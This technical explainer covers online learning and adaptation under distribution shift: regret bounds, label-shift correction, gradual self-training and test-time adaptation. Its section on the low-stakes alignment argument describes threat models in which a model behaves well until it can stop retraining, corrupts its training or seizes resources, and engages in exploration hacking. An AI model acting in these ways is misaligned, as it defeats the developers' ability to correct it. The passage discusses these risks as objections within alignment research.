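### Gradient descent against a fixed competitor

Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at each step in the direction that lowers the current loss: x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg_t, where g_t is the gradient and η the step size. The distance to any fixed competitor u then changes as follows:

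‖x_{t+1} − u‖² = ‖x_t − u‖² − 2η g_t·(x_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖²

If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never dips below any of its tangents, then f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) is at most g_t·(x_t − u). So whenever the learner does much worse than u, its next step brings it closer to u. It can't keep getting closer for ever. Let r be the starting distance to u and G the largest size of a gradient. Summing over T steps gives

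static regret ≤ r²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With η = r/(G√T), the bound is rG√T. If r and G are 1, the total after a million steps is at most 1,000, or an average of 0.001 per step. The proof doesn't depend on where the losses come from, so the bound holds under any distribution shift.

Comparing a learner with the best fixed model can be misleading under distribution shift, because that fixed model may itself perform poorly. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which the model is a single number x. The loss is x² for the first half of the steps and x² − 2x for the second half, so the best value jumps from 0 to 1. The best fixed value is 0.5, and its loss is 0.25 higher than the lowest possible loss at every step.

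Suppose gradient descent starts at 0 and uses step sizes of 1/(2t), a standard choice for losses of this kind. Then x is the average of all past best values, and after the jump it moves so slowly that it reaches 0.5 only at the end. The total loss equals that of the best fixed value, so the static regret is zero, but the dynamic regret is T/4, or 250,000 over a million steps. With a constant step size of 0.01 and no noise, x would have come within 0.01 of the new best value about 230 steps after the jump.

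### Following a competitor that moves

If the best model can change arbitrarily at every step, no learner can keep its dynamic regret small. Bounds therefore depend on the path variation V, the sum of the distances between successive distributions. Besbes and colleagues measure each distance by the largest change in any model's loss:

V = Σ max over x of |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)|

When f_t is the risk on the distribution at step t, each term is the discrepancy between one step and the next.

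Their method restarts gradient descent every b steps, which leaves two sources of regret:

- Each block of b steps has a static regret of about √b. There are T/b blocks, so the total is about T/√b.
- The best fixed model for a block may be worse than the best model at each step. If the losses change by v within the block, this costs at most 2v per step, so the total over all blocks is at most 2bV.

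Longer blocks reduce the first total and increase the second. With b = (T/V)^(2/3), both totals are of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). The rate depends on the feedback. A labelled example gives the learner a noisy gradient, but sometimes the learner observes only a noisy value of its own loss, such as the profit from the price it chose. A strongly convex loss, such as the squared error in the example above, curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. The table shows the average regret per step for T = 1,000,000, with constants and logarithms dropped.

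| Losses | Feedback | Dynamic regret | Average, V = 1 | Average, V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy gradient | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Strongly convex | Noisy gradient | (VT)^(1/2) | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Strongly convex | Noisy loss value | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Convex | Noisy loss value | V^(1/5)T^(4/5) | 0.06 | 0.25 |

In the top row, the learner restarts every 10,000 steps when V is 1 and every 100 steps when V is 1,000. If V grows in proportion to T, the average does not shrink however long the learner runs. With a steady drift of Δ per step, V is TΔ and the average is Δ^(1/3), the same cube root as for the best training window. The theorems also require limits on the size of the losses and gradients. They require feedback at every step too, although some methods reach the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate without labels under label shift.

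Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the first three rates by more than a constant factor, or a logarithmic factor in the second row. For V = 1, the worst case has about 100 blocks of 10,000 steps, with a change of about 0.01 between blocks. Sampling error over 10,000 examples is also about 0.01, so by the time a learner could recognise one change, the next has occurred. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses a similar construction to prove a lower bound of the same form for linear bandits, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes.

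A single jump can have the same V and cause far less regret. A learner that restarted exactly at the jump would have a regret of about 1,400 over the million steps, instead of 10,000. V alone is therefore a rough guide to how difficult a sequence is.

Choosing the block length requires an estimate of V, and a poor estimate can make the guarantee much worse. If a team plans for V = 1 and restarts every 10,000 steps, but V turns out to be 32, the guarantee worsens to about 0.3 per step, compared with 0.03 for the right block length. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) proves that a learner can reach the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate without knowing V. However, the bound includes a factor that grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the result is of little use for large models.

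### One long failure or many small errors

Suppose a system makes one decision a minute, with a loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Over a million decisions, which take almost two years, a dynamic regret of 10,000 averages 0.01 per decision. The system could be wrong one percentage point more often than necessary throughout. It could also make the best possible decisions except during one week, when it gets every decision wrong and a better model would have got them all right.

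Strongly adaptive regret distinguishes the two. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) contrasts it with plain adaptive regret, which sets a single limit for stretches of every length. In the worst case that limit is at least of order √T, or 1,000 here, so it cannot rule out 1,000 wrong decisions in a row. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) gives a strongly adaptive limit that is lower for shorter stretches, of order √(τ log T) for a stretch of τ steps.

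| Stretch of steps | Regret allowed | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 372 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 12 | No useful limit |

With constants dropped, the learner can make needlessly wrong decisions for at most about 14 steps in a row. Such a run can begin right after a shift, so the guarantee also limits how long the learner takes to recover.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) keeps regret low on every stretch of time by running many copies of an ordinary learner, which start at different times and run for different lengths. It gives more influence to the copies that have recently done well. When one copy runs for exactly the stretch in question, the regret is that copy's regret plus the extra loss from not relying on it from the start. Any other stretch can be split into pieces that each match one copy's run, and the lengths of these pieces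 shrink so fast that their total regret stays close to that of one learner on the whole stretch. For a million steps, about 20 copies are active at a time, which takes little compute for a linear model but a lot for a large network.

### The low-stakes argument

Whether a temporary failure is acceptable depends on how much harm it can do. In the 2021 post *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases eventually corrects it. These bad periods do little harm overall because each decision matters little. He argues that developers can then concentrate on finding a good training objective,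 without having to anticipate every difficult case.

The formal version compares the system with an aligned one, which is about as capable and does what its developers intend. Let D be the largest difference in expected value that any single decision can make, assuming aligned decisions at every later step. Let K be the delay, in decisions, before the system has trained on a given case. (Christiano writes ρ and k.) The target is a total loss of value, compared with the aligned system, of order

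DK√T

The derivation starts with a sequence of T aligned decisions and replaces them one at a time, from first to last, with the real system's decisions. Each replacement changes the expected value by at most D. The final sequence is exactly what the real system does, so the total loss of value is the sum of the losses from the replacements. That sum is a regret, and gradient descent keeps it to order D√T when K is 1, provided that the training loss is convex and measures the regret without bias, and that the aligned competitor is a fixed model. Christiano expects longer delays to work basically the same way.

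Suppose a system makes a million decisions that together are worth $1 million.

| Largest harm from one decision (D) | Delay in decisions (K) | DK√T |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $1,000 |
| $1 | 100 | $100,000 |
| $1 | 10,000 | $10 million |
| $10,000 | 1 | $10 million |

The bound in the third row is uninformative because a million decisions that each lose at most $1 can't lose more than $1 million in total. The bound in the last row allows a loss ten times the system's total output.

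For convex losses, a team could reduce the penalty for delay by running K separate learners and giving each one every Kth decision, so that each gets feedback on one decision before making its next. Each learner's regret is then about D√(T/K). The total is about D√(KT), or $100,000 in the third row, which is still proportional to D.

The bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so, as Christiano notes, it eventually becomes small compared with the total value of a system that stays in use. At a million decisions a day, each still worth $1 on average, the bound in the second row falls to 1% of the total value after 100 days. The bound in the last row takes about 2,700 years to fall to 1%.

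The √T also depends on the competitor being fixed. If the best aligned model keeps changing, the dynamic rate applies instead. With V = 1,000 and losses measured in units of D, the first row becomes $100,000. Christiano replies that similar methods give bounds against competitors that change along with the system. He argues that comparing the system with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training would also be enough, although he expects that to be harder. One fixed model may be enough under covariate shift, but under concept shift it can succeed only if something in the input, such as the date, indicates which rule applies.

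### Objections to the argument

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof does not apply to them. Christiano concedes this but argues that if gradient descent can't find the best parameters, both the aligned and the unaligned model perform worse, so regret should be measured against the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. His argument makes the bound plausible but does not prove it, and he was prepared to change his mind if experiments showed problems with such bounds.

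The training signal must also be right in the new situations. A retrained model does not have to generalise far, because it learns from the cases that arise, but someone or something must still judge its decisions in those cases. If the judges consistently approve of a harmful kind of decision, retraining reinforces it. The measured regret can then be zero while the true loss grows by up to D at every step. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, since some consequences take years to appear, so he aims only to do as well as the aligned system in expectation, given what people know at the time. He also warns that even if every change is slow, the world could still deteriorate in thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

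Retraining also cannot undo an irreversible act, so the argument assumes that AI systems cannot corrupt their training or take control of resources before people can retrain them. The definition of D makes this a strong condition. If 100 decisions could together cause a disaster costing $1 billion, at least one of them must be able to do $10 million of harm, so D is at least that large. Good behaviour so far does not show that D is small. A model that recognised the situation might behave well until it could stop the retraining. Even without such a strategy, a bound of 1,000 serious errors permits all 1,000 to occur in a row after years without one. Christiano treats the prevention of catastrophes as a separate problem.

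*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment intended to meet the low-stakes condition. An AI agent does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends back a report, and the developers reset the data centre. The reset limits how many harmful actions the agent can coordinate. A second copy of the agent answers researchers' questions but cannot run code.

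Developers would have two AI systems debate each answer before a human judge to get a reliable training signal, and would continue this training during deployment to stop the error rate from rising. Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible yet. One gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some high-reward strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A low error rate would also not be enough in high-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can cause extreme harm.

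### Do neural networks behave as if such bounds held?

Later experiments tested the part of the argument that Christiano could not prove. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured the inequality that the proof for gradient descent takes from convexity. Let F be the average loss, ∇F its gradient, and x* the final parameters from an earlier training run. Their convexity ratio is

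Σ ∇F(x_t)·(x_t − x*) / Σ [F(x_t) − F(x*)]

For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1. If it is lower but still positive, the proof still works but gives a weaker bound. For example, a ratio of 0.1 makes the bound ten times larger. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was consistent with convexity for AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent, and stayed above 0.5 for ordinary gradient descent with momentum. For the language model BERT it was between 0.1 and 1. For GPT-2 it was negative with both methods, so the usual proof fails. The results on ImageNet were similar.

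In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that the loss curve of a 210-million-parameter Llama-type language model had nearly the same shape as a bound from convex theory, even though training such a model is not a convex problem. Both curves dropped suddenly when the step size began to shrink at the end of training. The team then used the theory to choose step sizes for continued training, which noticeably improved the models.

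*Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) fitted a similar formula to the first half of several training runs and used it to predict the second half. After a short initial period, the predictions had an R² of at least 0.95 for an image classifier on ImageNet and for GPT-2. *Universal scaling law* (2026) builds on this result to choose step sizes for larger models.

The two sets of GPT-2 findings are compatible because Tran and colleagues tested whether one step of the proof holds, while Bu and colleagues tested whether a formula describes the loss curve once its constants have been fitted to the data. The fitted constants no longer represent the starting distance and the gradient size, so a good fit doesn't give a guarantee. These experiments also used fixed datasets, so they are encouraging about training in general but provide no direct evidence about regret after a shift.

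*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2024) gives a counterexample for changing tasks, using a single artificial neuron that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the neuron has learned one task, and the next requires the opposite weights and a suitably low threshold term. The right output is now zero on every input that activates the neuron, so training only makes it less active. The inputs on which it should be active produce no gradient, because its output there is zero. Farias and Jozefiak prove that with small steps the average regret stays above a positive constant forever, even with a moderate penalty on large weights. If the learner instead draws new random weights whenever the neuron becomes almost inactive, the average regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, under some conditions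 on the new task.

An adversary chose the new task in this proof, and a large network has many neurons that could take over. But networks can also lose their ability to learn under ordinary conditions. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) found that after long training, language models of up to 314 million parameters adapted more slowly to a new language, though the decline began later in larger models.

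## How fast can a model recover without labels?

A deployed model may get no labels for weeks, and unlabelled inputs alone do not show whether the correct label for a given input has changed. Recovery without labels therefore requires an assumption about how the new labels relate to the old ones. Label shift is one of the strongest such assumptions because it allows only the class frequencies to change.

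### New class frequencies from old error rates

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones. Under label shift both rates stay the same, because the inputs within each class look the same as before. If the classifier now flags 55% of all inputs and π is the unknown share of positives, then

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.55

so π = 0.35/0.7 = 50%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, apply this to any number of classes. Let A be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier predicts class i for an input of class j. Engineers can estimate A from labelled source data. Then

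predicted class frequencies on Q = A · (true class frequencies on Q)

and inverting A gives the true frequencies. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of this estimator in 1966.

The classifier can be inaccurate, as long as A has an inverse and the source data contain every class that occurs in Q. With two classes, A has an inverse whenever the classifier flags positives and negatives at different rates. However, a poor classifier makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, the 55% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and dividing by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 gives 2.2 points for π. If the two rates were 60% and 50%, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error for π would be 16 points.

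To correct the model, one multiplies each predicted probability by the new frequency of the class over its old frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier flu example, flu rises from 10% to 50% of patients, so its weight is 5 and the weight of "no flu" is 5/9. For a patient with a fever, this changes the odds of flu from even to 9 to 1, which gives the correct probability of 90%. The model needs no retraining, so recovery takes only as long as collecting enough inputs. In the first example, about 5,000 inputs reduce the standard error of π to 1 point.

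All of this fails if the inputs within a class change too. If a new scanner had raised the false-positive rate from 20% to 35%, a true rate of only 36% would produce the same 55% share of flagged inputs, so that share couldn't reveal the mistake.

### Class frequencies that keep changing

When the frequencies drift, a long window of inputs is out of date and a short one is noisy. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, handle this with gradient descent. They write the current risk as

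Σ over classes of (current frequency of the class) · (risk within the class)

The shift doesn't change the risk within each class, so the old labelled data can be used to estimate it, and the new inputs can be used to estimate the class frequencies. The resulting risk estimate is right on average, so gradient descent can use it almost as if it had labels. If V is the total change in class frequencies over T steps, the dynamic regret is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), the same rate that Besbes and colleagues proved for convex losses with labels. Under exact label shift, missing labels therefore increase the regret by only a constant factor, which grows as A gets closer to having no inverse.

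The best step size depends on V, which is not known in advance. Bai and colleagues therefore run several copies with different step sizes (nine for 10,000 steps) and give more weight to those with a lower estimated risk. On synthetic data with fast-changing frequencies, the average error was 7.8% without adaptation, 5.5% with one small step size and 4.0% with the ensemble. When the frequencies changed slowly, the single step size did as well as the ensemble. When they switched back and forth periodically, a version that used this pattern lowered the error from 4.3% to 3.4%.

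The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which rules out retraining several layers of a neural network. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, avoid this by leaving the classifier alone and tracking only the frequencies. Each new input gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of them. The method averages these estimates over stretches in which the frequencies seem stable, then reweights the classifier's output. For a fixed number of classes, its regret is of order

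T^(2/3)V^(1/3)/σ^(2/3) + √T/σ

up to logarithms, where σ is the smallest singular value of A, which is zero if A has no inverse. Baby and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on T and V by more than logarithmic factors. Their competitor is the original classifier, reweighted with the true frequencies, so a different classifier might still do better.

They tested both approaches on streams of 1,000 steps with ten inputs each and fast-changing frequencies. The table gives error rates.

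| Data | No adaptation | Gradient ensemble | Reweighting | Reweighting with true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 13% | 10% | 5.4% |
| Satellite images | 13% | 10% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| Clothing images | 15% | 12% | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| Research preprints | 23% | 21% | 19% | 7.7% |

The comparison favours reweighting because the team set aside few labelled examples for updating the models, and the ensemble improves when it has more. Reweighting's error is still 4 to 11 points above the last column's. That difference is its average regret per step and comes entirely from not knowing the current frequencies. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) also reports a trade-off between how fast an online estimate converges and how accurate it is.

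Unlabelled inputs can also improve the features that the classifier uses. Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, add self-supervised training, which learns from the inputs alone, to existing label-shift methods. This gave about as large a gain as the label-shift methods themselves, with similar regret guarantees. If the features are updated on a batch first, the risk estimate from that batch is no longer unbiased, so gradient methods have to estimate the risk before updating the features. On CIFAR-10, the feature updates raised the time per step from 0.07 to 17 seconds, so the team suggests doing them only about every 100 steps.

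### Gradual self-training

Label shift is a poor description of school portraits, because hairstyles and clothes change within each class. If the change is gradual and unlabelled photographs exist from the years in between, a model can instead follow it by labelling the data itself. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, call this gradual self-training:

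1. Train a classifier on labelled source data.
2. Use it to label the inputs from the next stage.
3. Train a new classifier on those labels.
4. Repeat until the last stage, which is the target distribution.

A small example shows why the stages help. Suppose one class sits at position 0 on a line and the other at 2, with the decision boundary halfway between them, at 1. At each stage both classes move 0.8 to the right. After one stage they are at 0.8 and 2.8, so the old boundary still labels both correctly, and retraining on those labels moves it to 1.8. After the next stage they are at 1.6 and 3.6, and the boundary at 1.8 is again correct. A model that skipped the middle stage would still have its boundary at 1. It would give both classes the same label, and retraining on those labels could not separate them.

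Kumar and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on a shift from portraits taken in 1905–1935 to portraits taken in 1969–1973, and on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees.

| Method | Digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on target inputs only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled inputs at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

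Regularisation and the use of definite labels both make a large difference to accuracy. Without regularisation, training a classifier on labels it already fits need not change it. In the example, the boundary at 1 fits the labels of the first stage perfectly, and it moves to 1.8 only because regularisation favours a wide margin. Turning regularisation off lowered accuracy on the digits from 83.8% to 45.8% in a separate set of runs, and more data did not close the gap. Using probabilities instead of definite labels lowered it to 44.1%, for much the same reason. The inputs must also change gradually. When the intermediate stages mixed in more and more fully rotated digits, gradual self-training reached only 33.5%.

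Errors can compound because each classifier learns the previous one's mistakes. Let s be the largest distance an input moves in one stage, as a fraction of the margin the classifier tries to keep. Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss after one stage is at most 2/(1 − s) times the loss before it, plus a term for the best achievable loss and one for sampling error. With s = 0.2, the factor is 2.5. Starting from a loss of 1%, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the bound on the loss is then 39% after three stages, 98% after four and vacuous after five. The researchers also construct a case in which the actual loss grows exponentially, from 1% to 50% in 14 stages.

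Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the multiplication with addition. Let Δ be the average Wasserstein distance between successive stages, which is roughly how far inputs and labels have to move to turn one distribution into the next. After k stages with n unlabelled inputs each,

target error ≤ source error + O(kΔ + k/√n)

plus a smaller term. The bound grows in proportion to k, not exponentially, and kΔ is the length of the path from P to Q. This suggests choosing stages along the shortest path. In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the target error fell and then rose as they added stages. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), accuracy improved with more stages and then levelled off.

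However, the additive bound doesn't show that self-training helps. By a lemma in the same paper, when any classifier moves from one distribution to another, its error rises by at most a constant times the distance between them. The distance from P to Q is at most kΔ, so the unadapted source model already has a bound of the same form, without the k/√n term. The older, exponential bound guarantees zero loss on a path of any length if a classifier can separate the classes at every stage and unlabelled data are unlimited, whereas the additive bound keeps growing with the path. The exponential bound therefore better explains why self-training works, but the additive bound is more realistic for a long path with some initial error.

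### How Tent works

Gradual self-training retrains the model at every stage, which is too slow for a model that has to answer each batch as it arrives. Test-time adaptation makes a small update per batch instead. *Tent* (2020) introduced a widely used method, which works as follows:

1. The model predicts class probabilities p for each input in the batch.
2. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p ln p, and averages it over the batch. The entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction between two classes, 0.33 for 90–10 and 0.06 for 99–1.
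3. It takes a gradient step that lowers this average.

Tent changes only the model's normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies the result by a number γ and adds a number β. Tent computes the means and standard deviations from the current batch and uses the gradient to adjust γ and β.

Entropy is a proxy loss that doesn't depend on whether a prediction is correct. With two classes, lowering the entropy always pushes the log-odds away from zero, which raises the probability of whichever class the model already predicts. If the model gives 60% to the wrong class, an update on that input alone makes the error worse. Tent helps when updates from correctly classified inputs also fix the model's features for misclassified ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a later method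 that, to limit such errors, learns only from inputs whose predictions have entropy below a threshold.

### How many steps recovery takes

*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a recovery time for methods of this kind. A model faces one shift, then receives batches of B unlabelled inputs from a fixed distribution. Its excess risk is its true loss minus that of a competitor, the model with the lowest proxy loss among those with parameters near the starting ones. The *recovery complexity* τ is the first step from which the probability that the excess risk exceeds ε is at most δ at each step. With δ = 5%, a recovered model's excess risk may still exceed ε about once in 20 steps.

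The speed depends on how well the proxy gradient g agrees with the gradient h of the true loss. Zhou and colleagues assume that

g·h ≥ α‖h‖² − ζ

If the bias ζ is zero, a small step along the proxy gradient lowers the true loss at least α times as fast as a step along the true gradient. A positive ζ allows the proxy to push the wrong way once ‖h‖² has fallen below ζ/α. When ζ is zero, the bounds are:

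- **Lower bound:** any method that sees only noisy proxy gradients needs at least on the order of C/(Bα²ε) steps.
- **Upper bound:** ordinary gradient descent on the proxy needs at most on the order of C/(Bα²ε) · ln((Δ + ε)/ε) steps, where Δ now limits the size of the shift in Wasserstein distance.

With labels, α would be 1, so recovery at α = 0.2 takes about 25 times as many batches if the gradients are equally noisy. The lower bound does not cover every label-free method. For example, it does not apply to label-shift correction, which uses the old confusion matrix instead of following a proxy gradient.

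C accounts for inputs that resemble their neighbours, like frames of a video. If the dependence between data i steps apart is at most ϱ^i, then

C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ)

and a batch of B is worth about B/C independent examples. For ϱ = 0.25, √ϱ is 0.5 and C is 5, so 64 examples count as about 13. For ϱ = 0.81, C is 37 and they count as fewer than two. With C = 5, B = 64, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, C/(Bα²ε) is about 20 steps. With α = 0.05 it is about 310.

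### Where the bounds come from

The lower bound uses two possible worlds again. The model has one parameter θ, and its true loss is ½(θ − m)², where m is 0 in one world and D in the other. If D = 2√(2ε), no θ has an excess risk below ε in both worlds, so a method that recovers reliably must have worked out which world it is in. Its only evidence is the proxy gradient. The average gradient differs by αD between the worlds, and the noise has variance σ²C/B, where σ² is the variance for a single example. Each step therefore supplies B(αD)²/(2σ²C) units of information, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Telling the worlds apart with error probability δ takes at least 2(1 − 2δ)² units, so

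τ ≥ σ²C(1 − 2δ)² / (2Bα²ε)

For the upper bound, Zhou and colleagues follow the average excess risk from step to step. They assume that ‖h‖² is at least 2μ times the excess risk for some constant μ, so the gradient can't vanish while the model is still far from its target. With step size η,

new excess ≤ (1 − 2ηαμ) · old excess + ηζ + η² · (gradient and noise terms)

Repeating this shrinks the initial excess by a constant factor per step, so the size of the shift enters the formula only through a logarithm. The last term leaves a remainder proportional to η. Keeping that remainder below the target requires η to be proportional to ε, which produces the factor 1/ε. The proof then uses Markov's inequality to turn the bound on the average into a bound on a probability, which introduces another factor of about 1/δ. The formula above omits this factor because it treats δ as a constant, but the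 factor is 20 when δ = 5%.

The upper bound also requires BG² ≤ σ²C, where B is the batch size and G is the largest size of a gradient. The variance of a gradient can't exceed G², so unless σ² overstates the noise, B can be at most C. A batch of 64 with C = 5 is well outside this range. Outside it, the same proof gives a bound that stops improving as the batch grows.

The team's simulation suggests that this is a weakness of the proof. It used a single parameter whose best value jumped from 0 to 3, with σ = 3, ε = 1 and a small bias of ζ = 0.001. The table shows mean recovery times over 100 runs.

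| α | Batch size | Lower bound | Measured steps | Upper-bound formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 59 | 322 | 312 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 16 | 77 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4.1 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.7 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 65 | 324 | 312 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 82 | 78 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 1.0 | 6 | 4.9 |

Some measured recovery times exceed the upper bound because its formula omits constants. Halving α roughly quadrupled the recovery time, and quadrupling the batch size cut it by a factor of three to four, even at a batch size of 64. A larger batch therefore reduces the number of steps needed to recover but hardly reduces the number of examples.

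This simulation is a mild test of the theory because its loss has exactly the shape that the theorems assume, it had no correlation between inputs, and it varied neither ε nor ζ. The theorem also sets the step size in proportion to αB, so even a run without noise would take a number of steps proportional to 1/(α²B). Zhou and colleagues also measured the alignment of Tent's gradients on image benchmarks, where it turned negative in the setting where Tent failed.

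### From one shift to a whole stream

A stream may drift at every step, so there may be no fixed distribution to recover on. The theory therefore replaces the stream with a simplified one made of constant segments, and a new segment starts whenever the original distribution has moved more than Δ/2 from where the current segment began. If the path variation is V, the simplified stream has at most about 2V/Δ jumps.

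Let K be the number of jumps and T the number of steps. Each of the K + 1 segments can have up to τ bad steps while the model recovers, and after that a step is bad with probability at most δ. The expected fraction of bad steps is therefore at most

δ + (K + 1)τ/T

With K = 9, τ = 100, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.05 + 1,000/10,000 = 0.15. The proof assumes that the model recovers within τ steps on each segment. This assumption doesn't follow from the earlier theorem, because the model trains on the drifting data and not on the simplified stream.

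The simplification also adds an error of up to ΛΔ, where Λ is a constant that combines several smoothness limits, so the target ε must be larger than ΛΔ. A smaller Δ lowers this error but creates more segments. Δ must be at least twice the largest change in a single step, so after one abrupt shift of size s, the target must exceed 2Λs. The paper's inequalities imply that such a shift raises the excess risk of an unadapted model by at most 2Λs. For a single abrupt shift, the whole-stream guarantee therefore allows at least as much error as the shift could add without adaptation. The guarantee is more informative about slow drift, where many small changes can add up to a large loss.

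A limit on the number of bad steps also limits dynamic regret. If the excess risk never exceeds 1 and a fraction ρ of steps is bad, dynamic regret over T steps is at most T(ε + ρ). With ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.15 and T = 10,000, this limit is 2,000, or 0.2 per step. For fixed ε and ρ, it grows in proportion to T, unlike the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate for label shift.

### Does a biased proxy impose an error floor?

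Zhou and colleagues conclude that a biased proxy creates an error floor, below which no algorithm can reliably recover. Their lower bound does not imply this. For a general ζ it is, with constants dropped,

C / (Bα(√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²)

which gets smaller as ζ grows. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, raising ζ from 0 to 0.1 divides it by about 12. An error floor would make the required time infinite for small enough ε, but when ζ is positive this expression never exceeds C/(4Bαζ). It falls because a larger ζ leads the proof to use two worlds that lie further apart and are easier to distinguish. A better bound is available at once: every problem with no bias also satisfies the condition for a positive ζ, so the worst case still takes at least on the order of C/(Bα²ε) steps. That bound is finite too.

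The claimed floor comes from the upper bound, which requires ζ/(αμ) ≤ εδ/2. This condition is sufficient for the proof. If it fails, gradient descent with that step size may not reach the target, but another method still might. The paper's other assumptions rule out such a floor because they make the proxy loss strongly convex, so gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps converges to the model that minimizes the proxy loss. That model is the competitor, so the excess risk goes to zero for any ζ, although perhaps more slowly.

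Tent's loss is probably not strongly convex. For a single input, entropy is highest at a 50–50 prediction and falls on both sides, so there is no single best prediction to converge to, and the side the model ends up on depends on where it starts.

If the competitor is the best classifier for the true loss, there is a limit to how far a model can recover without labels. Suppose the true loss is ½θ² and the proxy is lowest at θ = 0.3. A model that settles at 0.3 has recovered completely by the paper's definition, but its loss is still 0.045 above the minimum, and more unlabelled data will not reduce this residual gap. Among models near the starting point, the gap is at most ζ/(2αμ) under the theory. Where the upper bound applies, its condition on ζ keeps the gap below εδ/4, which is negligible. Outside that range the gap can be large, and measuring it requires labels from Q.

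## Why does adaptation without labels sometimes make a model worse?

After enough updates on a proxy loss computed from unlabelled inputs, a model may be far less accurate than if it had not been adapted. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) calls this *collapse* and counts a model as collapsed once its accuracy is below that of the same model without adaptation.

### How confidence leads to collapse

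Tent's loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, so it is zero whenever the model is certain of every prediction, even if it labels every image "cat".

Suppose noise causes a model to misclassify some photographs of dogs as cats. Tent then updates the model to be more confident in "cat" for those photographs. The few parameters it adjusts affect every image, so the update also pushes other borderline images towards "cat". The next batch then contains more wrong "cat" predictions, which push the model further in the same direction.

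*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) proves a bound for the end of this process, when the model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch. If the batch's average entropy is L, that class's average predicted probability is at least e^(−L), which is 50% for L = 0.69, 90% for L = 0.1 and 99% for L = 0.01. Lowering the entropy further therefore gives that class nearly all the probability, whatever the images show.

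Adaptation can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Press and colleagues demonstrate this with two classes of points in a plane and a normalisation layer followed by a linear classifier. The shift rotates the points slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. Tent raised accuracy and kept it high when the noise had a variance of 4 in its main direction, but at a variance of 25 accuracy rose and then collapsed. A linear classifier is more confident about points further from its boundary, so it can lower the entropy of its predictions by relying on the direction in which the points are most spread out, even if that spread is noise. An early gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that further adaptation is safe.

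### A long enough test

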